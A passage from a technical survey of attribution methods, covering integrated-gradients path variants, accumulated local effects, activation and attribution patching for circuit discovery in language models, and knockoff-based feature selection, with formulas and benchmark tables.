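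α = (1 − ω) × (1 − σ / largest σ)

Each pattern fades in over a fraction ω of the path. With the recommended ω = 0.4, the largest pattern fades in between α = 0 and 0.4, and the smallest between about 0.6 and 1. At ω = 1, all patterns fade in together and the method becomes ordinary IG.

A black baseline and an image of four pixels, three white (1) and one black (0), show what happens on the way:

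| Pixel | After the first pattern | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1.17 | 1 |
| Upper right | 0.72 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0.72 | 1 |
| Lower right | 0.45 | 0 |

The lower right pixel brightens and then returns to black, so it can receive an attribution even though it equals its baseline value. This partly fixes a limitation of IG, which gives black pixels zero attribution when the baseline is black. But the upper left pixel temporarily becomes brighter than white, which is impossible in a real image.

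The path also fails IG's symmetry axiom. Suppose the output is the product of the two upper pixels. These pixels have equal values and equal roles, but they receive 0.28 and 0.72 if the second pattern starts only after the first has finished. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry, in which the attribution map turns or mirrors with the image if turning the image by 90 degrees or mirroring it never changes the classifier's output.

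Spectral IG is slightly slower than IG, at 1.21 seconds per image against 1.05. The order of patterns makes sense for photographs, where large patterns tend to be shapes and small ones textures or noise. In a small test on text, the method came close to IG only when ω was large. It is of little use for tables, because a row of financial ratios, for example, has no natural arrangement as a matrix.

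### FRInGe

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) first choose the predictions the path should pass through, then search for images that produce them. The path starts at the network's prediction for the input and heads toward equal probabilities for all classes, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a baseline image.

The square roots of a set of probabilities form a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. FRInGe follows the shortest arc on this sphere. With two classes, the halfway point between near certainty and an even split is a prediction of about 85% and 15%, whereas averaging the probabilities would give about 75% and 25%.

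At each step, FRInGe solves a system of equations for a change in the image that moves the prediction toward the next target. The system also discourages large changes to pixels and changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. As a result, FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image, depending on the network, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for IG with 300 steps. A variant called FRInGe-B avoids the most demanding computations by tracking only the probability of the predicted class against all others.

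The path may stop before the probabilities are equal, and the attributions explain only the change up to the image it reaches. Numerical errors add further inaccuracy. On the network ResNet-50, the attributions missed the change in output by 42% on average, but on ResNet-18 they missed it by only 1%.

Smoothness seems to matter more than the geometry of predictions. Martino and Tschiatschek tested a version that kept the geometry but dropped the preference for smooth images. On ResNet-18, the insertion score fell from 0.49 to 0.35, below plain IG's 0.42. This version also scored below IG on the other five networks. They tuned each version separately, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of smoothness.

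### Which guarantees survive

Every one of these paths still satisfies completeness, apart from numerical error, but the ends of the path differ between methods, and so do the other guarantees:

| Method | Attributions add up to the change between | Linear in the model? | What the path depends on besides the two ends and the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | baseline and input | yes | nothing |
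| Guided IG | baseline and input | no | nothing |
| Manifold IG | reconstructions of baseline and input | yes | generative model |
| Geodesic IG | baseline and input, approximately | no | sampled points or β |
| IG² | last image reached and input | no | reference image and internal activations |
| Spectral IG | baseline and input | yes | arrangement of pixels |
| FRInGe | last image reached and input | no | preference for smooth images |

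Linearity fails when the path depends on the model, because the sum of two models may have a different path from either one. Manifold IG and Spectral IG keep linearity because their paths don't depend on the classifier. IG² also loses implementation invariance because its path depends on internal activations, which can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input. Paths on which a feature's value reverses direction can also violate non-decreasing positivity.

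Sarpong and Commey say that studies should report their choice of path, among other choices, alongside their attributions. Studies that use Manifold IG should therefore also report the generative model, since two analysts with different autoencoders can get different explanations of the same prediction.

### How the methods compare on the same images

Two of the 2026 papers tested several of these methods on ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, using insertion and deletion tests like those of Walker and colleagues. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The two papers scale their scores differently, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

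| Method | Kim and colleagues | Martino and Tschiatschek |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.237 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.301 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.208 |
| Geodesic IG | not tested | 0.295 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.190 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.467 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | not tested |
| FRInGe | not tested | 0.362 |
| FRInGe-B | not tested | 0.446 |

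Plain IG performs about as well as Manifold IG, the method designed to stay nearest the data. Kim and colleagues compared the two on three collections of photographs and three networks. Manifold IG was never more than 0.003 ahead, and IG led in all six comparisons on pets and flowers, the two collections that Zaher and colleagues had used. Martino and Tschiatschek tested a simplified Manifold IG with only 12 points on its path, and IG had the better deletion score on all six of their networks. Manifold IG had lower infidelity in that test, as it did in the original paper. A realistic path may therefore make attributions steadier or better scaled without ranking pixels better.

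Following gradients toward another class gave inconsistent results. On flower images with ResNet-18, IG scored 0.177, but IG² scored 0.019 and adversarial gradient integration scored 0.014. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that IG² did better than IG on all three networks they tested, but Martino and Tschiatschek found that IG² had a lower insertion score than IG on all six networks they tested.

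Results for Guided IG conflict even for the same type of network. With ResNet-101, Martino and Tschiatschek measured a deletion score of 0.243 for Guided IG and 0.278 for IG, where lower is better. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* reports the opposite order, with 0.577 for Guided IG and 0.388 for IG. IG also scored better on deletion for all five other networks tested in that paper. The papers use different test procedures and may use different trained weights, so a ranking from one may not hold in another setting.

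Geodesic IG beat IG on both insertion and deletion for all six networks in Martino and Tschiatschek's test. But its attributions had the wrong scale, with infidelity ranging from 3,810 to 6,290, compared with less than 0.5 for IG. Only the pixel ranking was therefore useful in that implementation.

Blur IG, Spectral IG and the two versions of FRInGe score highest in the table, and all of them favour smooth images. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this may explain part of their success. They also note that their insertion and deletion tests replace pixels with blurred ones, which may favour Blur IG. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence from a test that doesn't use altered images. Spectral IG's highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object 67% of the time, compared with 65% for Blur IG.

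Some methods combine the two aims, such as Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, which moves features with small gradients first while keeping the path close to the data.

### Accumulated local effects

When only one feature moves, the path cannot bend. An analyst can still stay near the data by making every move short. The statisticians Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed such a method in 2020, called accumulated local effects (ALE):

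1. Divide the feature's range into bins.
2. For each row in a bin, set the feature to the bin's lower edge and then to its upper edge, keep the other features unchanged, and record the difference in output.
3. Average the differences within each bin, and add up the averages from the lowest bin upward.

The result is a curve:

ALE(v) = sum over bins up to v of the average of [F(upper edge, other features) − F(lower edge, other features)]

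Apley and Zhu then shift the curve so that its average over the data is zero. Each row contributes only to the bin that contains its value, so no row moves farther than the width of its bin.

The earlier example of two clouds with features of variance 1 shows how much this differs from a long lambda path. With bins one unit wide, raising feature 1 has these effects:

| Feature 1 rises from | Share of all rows in this bin | Rise in the share predicted as B, percentage points |
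|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 17% | 0.3 |
| 2 to 3 | 8% | 3.7 |
| 3 to 4 | 8% | 3.7 |
| 4 to 5 | 17% | 0.3 |

The curve rises by about 8 points between 1 and 5. If we instead set feature 1 to 1 and then to 5 in every row, the share predicted as B rises by 50 points. Most of that increase comes from rows that end up in the empty corners of the plot.

The ALE curve is computed from moves that stay close to real rows. It makes feature 1 look almost unimportant, although the classifier uses both features equally. Feature 2 usually keeps a row well inside its own class, so a small change in feature 1 rarely affects the prediction. Swap Integral detects feature 1 in this example, but only with a path that runs far beyond the data. Staying close to real data can therefore make a relevant feature's signal too weak for feature selection to find.

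Even short moves can extrapolate. Ewald and colleagues' model predicts the difference between two identical features, and moving only one of them, however slightly, produces an impossible row. The ALE curve of the first feature has a slope of one, although the model's prediction on real data is always zero.

ALE also differs from Swap Integral in that it describes how the output changes over a feature's range and does not use the true labels. The curve combines changes from different rows, so it does not trace the path of any one company. However, ALE takes little compute. Each feature needs two predictions per row regardless of the number of bins, while Swap Integral needs one prediction per row for every grid point on the path.

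## Moving internal activations of a language model toward replacements

The same procedure works on values inside a model. A language model turns a prompt into token embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and passes them through layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The outputs of these components are activations. To find out which components produce a behaviour, researchers replace an activation with its value on a slightly different prompt.

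### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris".
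4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

Let M be a score such as the log-probability of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". If a is the activation on the Colosseum prompt and a′ its value on the Louvre prompt, then

effect = M(Colosseum prompt, with the activation set to a′) − M(Colosseum prompt)

Like Swap, this method measures the change only at λ = 1. The choice of second prompt matters as much as the choice of replacement value does for a table. The Louvre prompt locates components that deal with the landmark, while an Italian translation of the first prompt would locate those that deal with the language. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, just as a feature equal to its fixed baseline does.

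Every replacement needs its own run of the model, so the number of runs grows with the number of parts tested. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and the much larger Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### One gradient as a shortcut

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a linear approximation that avoids these runs:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · [gradient of M with respect to the activation, at a]

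The dot means adding up the products for all the numbers in the activation. Two forward runs give a and a′ for every component, and one backward run gives all the gradients.

The approximation fails when the output is saturated at a. Suppose M is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and the activation is 6 on the clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour, and 0 on the "corrupted" prompt. Replacing 6 with 0 lowers M from 0.998 to 0.5.

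| Where the gradient comes from | Estimated change in M |
|---|---|
| Clean end, at 6 | −0.015 |
| Corrupted end, at 0 | −1.5 |
| Average of the two ends | −0.76 |
| Average of 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 | −0.35 |
| Average of the midpoints 0.6, 1.8, 3, 4.2 and 5.4 | −0.498 |
| True change | −0.498 |

The gradient at the clean end makes the activation look irrelevant, and the one at the corrupted end overstates its effect by a factor of three. Gradients at five well-chosen points along the path almost recover the true change.

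Attention heads can saturate in this way. If the other positions stay fixed, the share of attention a head gives to one position is a logistic function of how well that position's "key" matches the head's "query". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that attribution patching ranked many important keys and queries far too low. Their fix recomputes the attention shares exactly after each replacement and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all keys and queries together, this takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

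Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure unrelated to saturation, which can occur when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the total is 0.2, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a quarter brings the estimated total to zero. They therefore repeat the backward run once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

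### Averaging gradients along the way

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over m points between the two activations:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/m) × [sum of the gradients at m points on a + λ(a′ − a)]

If only this activation moves, the exact integral equals the effect of activation patching, by completeness. The average is then only a numerical approximation of the effect of replacing the activation and running the model again.

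Marks, Rager and colleagues applied this formula to the features of sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term. These directions are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Marks and colleagues used ten points per path on Pythia-70M, a small language model. A single gradient was accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early layers, where averaging gradients along the path helped significantly.

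In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) instead interpolate the token embeddings of the two prompts and let every activation follow. They score edges, the connections from one component u to a later component v. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), uses

score(u, v) = (a′(u) − a(u)) · (1/m) × [sum over k = 1 to m of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, at embeddings e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)]

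where e and e′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) uses only the gradient at e.

Interpolating activations takes more computation than interpolating embeddings because changing an activation also changes everything downstream of it. Embeddings come first, so each interpolated run covers every layer and head. Interpolating activations requires a separate set of runs for each layer, or for each head if the heads are changed one at a time. With five interpolation points, GPT-2 small needs 5 gradient computations for the embeddings, and at least 60 for its 12 layers or 720 for its 144 heads.

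They also measure different things. Interpolating embeddings changes the model's other activations along with the one being scored, so adding more points does not bring the score closer to the effect of activation patching. This may explain why Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects than EAP's did, even though its estimation errors were generally smaller by only a tiny fraction of their size.

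Averaging gradients also works with metrics that a single gradient cannot handle, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the clean prompt, so its gradient there is also zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

### Necessary or sufficient

Researchers can patch in either direction. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising, tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these experiments are not mirror images, and use logic gates to show why. Their gates can be written as formulas in which A and B are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the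 size of the score for A:

| | A and B: output A×B | A or B: output A + B − A×B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A, keep B clean | 1 | 0 |
| Restore A, keep B corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the clean end | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted end | 0 | 1 |
| Average gradient as A and B move together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the output needs both components, noising finds each of them and denoising finds neither. When either component is enough, the results are reversed.

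The gradients at the two ends differ here because they measure different effects, and both are exact. In the logistic example, they differed because both were poor approximations to a change of the same size. A researcher who sees two different gradients cannot tell these cases apart without running the patched model. Averaging the gradients over a path on which both components move detects A in either gate, which is useful for a search, but a score of 0.5 does not show whether A is necessary or sufficient.

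Descriptions of attribution patching also differ on where to take the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it with the gradient on the clean input, while *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a linear approximation around a corrupted activation. Two attribution patching scores may therefore not be comparable.

Real models contain something like the "or" gate. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads take over part of their work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so noising revealed only the remaining 30%. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a set of components "the mechanism" just because patching it changes the output, since patching other sets might change it too. It recommends testing both directions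 as a practical step toward establishing necessity.

### Are the in-between activations realistic?

Researchers often argue for patching in activations from a second prompt, rather than setting activations to zero, because the model really produces the copied values. But a copied value may never occur together with the other activations in the run, just as shuffling one column of a dataset can produce an impossible row.

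*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for patching single coordinates. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The proof covers almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The paper also reports unnatural activations in experiments with three common methods, including reconstructions from sparse autoencoders.

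Such activations are harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but misleading if they activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, because the output can then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates include interactions that grow with the distance between the original and the patched activation.

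These results cover only completed replacements. In the disc, the straight line between two natural activations stays inside, so interpolating the whole activation would be safer than patching one coordinate. Between separate clusters, such as the two clouds, the line crosses a gap. A blend of the embeddings for "Mary" and "John" does not correspond to any word, so the model never receives such an input in normal use. Hanna and colleagues suspect, but did not measure, that clean and corrupted activations are closer together than a photograph and a black image. This would make the points between them less extreme and might explain why their method needs few points.

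### Early comparisons

Most comparisons test how well the scores identify a circuit, a small set of components and edges that reproduces a behaviour. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) removed the edges with the lowest single-gradient scores. On average across their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods did.

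Hanna and colleagues argued that a circuit should also be faithful. To test this, they replaced the activations on all edges outside the circuit with corrupted ones and checked whether the behaviour survived. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully corrupted run. They compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks with GPT-2 small:

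- For indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives away a bottle of milk, the answer is Mary. Exact patching soon exceeded 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6.
- For naming the country of a capital city, EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.
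- For making verbs agree with their subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, the same part of the model where Marks and colleagues found that single gradients fall short.

Three points along the path were enough for EAP-IG, and Hanna and colleagues used five. Averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted ends did about as well on five of the six tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using both ends, as in the example with the two gates, rather than from the points between them. Interpolating activations, a slower method adapted from Marks and colleagues, also performed about as well as EAP-IG.

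Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 sparse-autoencoder features explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because their circuits also include the autoencoders' error terms, each of which represents a whole vector of activity that the features don't explain.

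*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the gradients to avoid saturation. On a task about countries and capitals, with 99.2% of edges removed, EAP-GP scored 83%, against 75% for EAP-IG and 44% for EAP. On IOI, at nearly the same circuit size, they scored 61%, 60% and 56%, respectively. An independent test in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) ranked EAP-IG above EAP-GP. On IOI, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP. EAP-IG also scored higher on that paper's second task and with a different way of building circuits.

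### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a shared benchmark with four models and fixed pairs of prompts. Besides IOI, its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a collection called ARC. To avoid favouring one circuit size, they measure faithfulness f at many sizes k, where k is the share of edges kept, and compute two areas:

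circuit performance ratio = ∫ f dk, and circuit-model distance = ∫ |1 − f| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1

The first rewards circuits that perform the task well. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that hurt performance can beat the full model. The second rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its weaknesses. These are some of the distances, where lower is better:

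| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Easy ARC, Llama-3.1 | Hard ARC, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |

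Mueller and colleagues conclude that interpolating embeddings works best on average over both measures. Its advantage over EAP, which uses a single gradient, is clearest for the performance ratio. In the results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), it does better than EAP on this measure in all eleven combinations of model and task. On IOI with GPT-2, for example, it scores 1.85 and EAP scores 1.20. On circuit-model distance, it does better than EAP in four combinations, equally well in four and worse in three.

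Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point to a deeper problem, which is that it tests edges one at a time. Isolating a circuit removes thousands of edges together, and their effects can depend on one another. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) likewise notes that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

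Teams in the shared task also found improvements that don't change the path. One team averaged the scores of several methods, including both kinds of EAP-IG, and raised the performance ratio on IOI with GPT-2 to 2.43. Another dropped edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the data. This matched or slightly improved the distance on most tasks, but on the colour questions with Llama-3.1 it gave a distance of 0.45, about three times that of either EAP-IG method.

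### Results from 2026

Zhang and Wang tested how well cheap scores match exact patching of attention heads and other single components. They trace most of the error of the single gradient to later parts of the network rather than to the patched component itself. Their correction therefore adds a term for the curvature of the whole remaining network, which takes one more backward run:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · gradient + ½ × (curvature of M in the direction a′ − a)

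For large replacements, they divide the path into several steps and apply the correction at each one. In the logistic example, a single correction at the clean end gives only −0.06 because the curvature there is also tiny. Five steps give −0.49.

The table shows their average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Single gradient | Average of 10 gradients | Curvature, 1 step | Curvature, 5 steps |
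|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 17.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | not run | 8.4 | 3.5 |

For example, one attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the single gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

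Averaging ten gradients takes the same number of backward runs as correcting for curvature in five steps, and in seven of nine comparisons with that number of runs, neither method was significantly better. Zhang and Wang call averaging infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task, yet they ran the five-step correction on Llama-3.1-8B. The number of backward runs cannot explain why they considered only averaging infeasible.

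The remaining errors are also puzzling. For Pythia-410M on IOI, the error was about 18.5% when gradients were averaged over 35 points, no better than with 10. Because the experiments moved one head at a time, averaging over more points should eventually reproduce exact patching, so something other than the number of points must be causing much of the error.

*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, while still using only as much compute as a single gradient. These coefficients approximate exact patching better than gradients do, particularly for MLP outputs.

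In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) search for circuits without using replacements, because the choice of corrupted prompt can change which components a method finds. They collect gradients on many paraphrases of the same prompts, extract the directions that these gradients share, and rank components by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, this method matched or outperformed EAP and its variants. They still needed corrupted activations to evaluate the circuits.

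## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

To measure the power of an importance score, researchers need to know which features are relevant. Real tables don't include that information, so most tests use labels that researchers generated from features they chose.

### Power on simulated clusters

Gimenez and colleagues built their simulated tables in three steps:

1. They drew random means, covariance matrices and proportions for a mixture of 5, 10 or 20 Gaussians, and sampled the rows from it.
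2. They picked the relevant features and drew one random cubic polynomial of those features for each class, with coefficients from a standard normal distribution.
3. For each row, they added a little noise to the value of every polynomial and assigned the class with the highest value.

They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features, drew knockoffs from it and selected features with several importance scores.

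The boundaries between such classes are curved, and whether a higher value of a feature favours a class depends on the other features. A linear model can barely represent this. Lasso coefficients, the usual score in earlier knockoff work, had almost no power on polynomial labels, while Swap Integral did better at every target FDR.

The main comparison covers five scores and all three numbers of Gaussians. Swap Integral had the most power in each case. Its power stayed high as the number of Gaussians grew, while the other scores lost power. The average share of false discoveries stayed within the target for every score.

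The simulation favors the method in two ways. Knockoffs drawn from a fitted Gaussian mixture are close to valid when the features follow such a mixture, so the FDR result is little evidence about data with other distributions. Shuffling also does worse on clustered data. The gap between Swap Integral and the other scores widened as the number of clusters grew, so Swap Integral's advantage may be smaller when the features form a single cluster.

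### Power on real features

For a more realistic test, Gimenez and colleagues took the features from three real tables and generated only the labels. They later ran the procedure on the real labels too, with a target FDR of 0.3:

| Table | Rows | Features | Real label | Features selected with the real label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 17,596 | 284 | breast cancer | 14 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 10 | success of a telemarketing call | 8 or 10 |
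| Polish bankruptcy | 10,503 | 64 | bankruptcy | 4 |

They repeated the procedure 100 times per table with generated labels, picking the relevant features at random and using noisy polynomials as before. Swap Integral had at least as much power as the other scores at every target FDR, and sometimes much more.

The bank table can show differences between scores only at lenient targets. With ten features, the knockoff+ rule selects nothing at any target below 0.1, and at exactly 0.1 it selects either all ten or none.

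Gimenez and colleagues had made the labels for these tables, so they knew which features were null and could have computed the share of false discoveries in each repetition. The average of these shares would not be the FDR, which also averages over new rows, but a value far above the target would still have been a warning. Later studies of brain scans and DNA data used this kind of check.

Gimenez and colleagues trained a neural network with four hidden layers of 100 units on the real labels. The 14 features selected for breast cancer include the number of cigarettes previously smoked daily, the length of the menstrual cycle and two measures of alcohol intake, but also ankle spacing width and distance to the nearest road. At a target false discovery rate of 0.3, up to about four of the 14 can be expected to be false. Gimenez and colleagues find the selections sensible and note that some agree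 with earlier literature. This is weak support, because it is easy to think of a reason why almost any health measure might be related to cancer.

For the bank table, the main text reports that the procedure selected eight of the ten features, but the appendix lists all ten. The appendix may include features that weren't selected. If the procedure did select all ten, that would be a reason to check the knockoffs, because poor knockoffs can give even null features positive W values.

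### Equation discovery with a linear model

Thanasutives and colleagues compared Swap Integral with two faster scores in a very different setting. They search for the equation that governs a physical system, such as Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

rate of change of u over time = 0.1 × (second spatial derivative of u) − u × (first spatial derivative of u)

The features are a library of candidate terms computed from noisy measurements of u, and the label is the rate of change of u over time. For Burgers' equation, the library has 49 terms, of which only two are relevant. The terms are strongly correlated because they all derive from the same measurements. A sparse linear model is appropriate because the equation's right-hand side is a weighted sum of terms.

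They drew 100 sets of knockoffs for each of five systems and combined the results. Besides Swap and Swap Integral, they tested a score based on SHAP values, which for a linear model is

|coefficient| × (average distance of the feature from its mean)

All three scores selected the same number of terms with the same share of false ones, and none missed a true term. Only their running times on a laptop differed. The last two systems have two equations each, so the table gives two counts for each.

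| System | Terms selected | False terms | SHAP-based score | Swap | Swap Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 | 6 | 6 s | 7 s | 67 s |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 7 | 5 | 6 s | 8 s | 77 s |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 3 | 0 | 6 s | 7 s | 74 s |
| Reaction–diffusion | 11 and 11 | 4 and 4 | 43 s | 74 s | 452 s |
| Gray–Scott | 6 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 20 s | 54 s | 380 s |

Swap Integral used ten grid points to Swap's one and took about ten times as long on the first three systems. It took only six or seven times as long on the last two because the times include work that all the scores share, such as drawing knockoffs and fitting the model.

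The identical selections are unsurprising. For a least-squares fit scored by squared error, Swap Integral is a constant multiple of Swap. The SHAP-based score depends on a column only through its spread and the size of its coefficient, so it gives W the same sign as Swap when a feature and its knockoff are equally spread out. The selections made with each score also included every true term, so the study could not show whether one score is more powerful than another. The study is a good reason to use the scores that need less computation with linear models, but it does not contradict the 2019 results for neural networks.

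False terms made up 75% and 71% of the selection on the first two systems, although the target FDR was 50%. For Korteweg–de Vries, the share stayed at 71% even when Thanasutives and colleagues lowered the target to 25%. The target limits the average share over many datasets, so one dataset per system cannot show whether the excess came from chance or poor knockoffs. Later stages of their method removed all the false terms.

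### Comparisons on nonlinear models

Mason and Fei compared several scores on nonlinear labels, though not Swap Integral. Their own score is the average absolute slope of the fitted model at the data points:

score of feature j = average over rows of |slope of the model with respect to feature j|^r

where r is a power that the analyst chooses. A random forest has no slopes, so they raise the feature by a small amount, 0.25 for a table of 1,024 rows, and divide the change in the prediction by that amount. The score therefore avoids long paths, but it cannot detect a boundary farther away.

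The simulated data had 1,024 rows and 128 features, a quarter of them categorical, drawn from mixtures of one, three or five Gaussians. Scores based on random forests had high power, but their FDR sometimes exceeded the target. Scores based on the slopes of neural networks kept the FDR closer to the target, with nearly as much power.

If the knockoffs are valid, any score that treats features and knockoffs alike keeps the share of false discoveries at or below the target on average. If the share exceeds the target with one such score but not with another, the knockoffs are probably invalid and only the first score is sensitive to the flaw. A low share of false discoveries with a weak score is therefore not good evidence that the knockoffs are valid.

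Mason and Fei also generated labels from real features. They used 5,562 samples of mouse tissue, each with 737 measurements of chemical marks on DNA plus the animal's sex and the tissue type, and made the labels depend on 25 of these features. In the simulations, the knockoff generator they judged most reliable combined random forests with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. This generator consistently exceeded the target FDR on the mouse data with linear labels, so the best method in a simulation may fail on real data.

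Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested feature selection with random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence. They did not test Swap Integral. On a breast cancer dataset, the number of features that competing methods selected varied considerably with the random seed.

Roquero Gimenez and Zou, who co-wrote the 2019 study, published their next paper, *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees* (2019), on finding features that matter only in part of the feature space, such as a gene variant that affects a disease only in carriers of another variant. In the main experiments, they scored features by logistic regression coefficients, which suited their simulated labels, instead of Swap Integral. The earlier study's experiments thus remain the main evidence that Swap Integral has more power with nonlinear classifiers.

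### Checks for a single analysis

An analyst can test many parts of the procedure on their own table:

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Swap one feature at a time with its knockoff and compare the joint distributions | A statistical test detects the swap |
| Plot the accuracy-drop curves of features and knockoffs | The curves of a feature and its knockoff rise together, or all curves stay flat until well beyond λ = 1 |
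| Vary the integration limit Λ, including 1 and 2 | The list of selected features changes substantially |
| Compare with the scores at λ = 1 | Many features have W values of opposite sign, or the selected features score only beyond λ = 1 |
| Repeat with new knockoffs | Few features appear on most of the lists |
| Plant synthetic labels | The average share of false discoveries exceeds the target, or power is low |
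| Add an artificial null feature | Its W is positive in clearly more than half of the repetitions |
| Measure how far path points lie from the data | Boundary crossings occur farther out than almost all real rows |
| For integrated gradients, compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output | The two differ by more than about 5%, or single attributions change when the number of steps doubles |

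To keep the FDR guarantee, the analyst should choose the settings for the final list before running these checks.

**Knockoffs.** Exchangeability requires the joint distribution to stay the same when any set of features is swapped with its knockoffs, and 64 features have about 18 billion billion sets. Barber and colleagues point out that it is enough to check the swap for each feature separately, which requires only 64 comparisons. Each comparison has to include all the other features and knockoffs. One suitable measure in *Deep Knockoffs* is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. Its estimate averages zero for exact knockoffs, and large positive values are evidence that the knockoffs are not exact.

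Curves that jump up and down between neighbouring grid points suggest a small test table or an irregular boundary. If every curve is exactly flat, the cause may be a coding error, such as comparing predicted probabilities with class labels. A linear model tests the code more precisely. If the model is fitted by ordinary least squares and scored with squared error on its training rows, every W for Swap Integral should be exactly 41.875 times the corresponding W for Swap when the trapezoid rule uses a spacing of 0.5 and a limit of 5.

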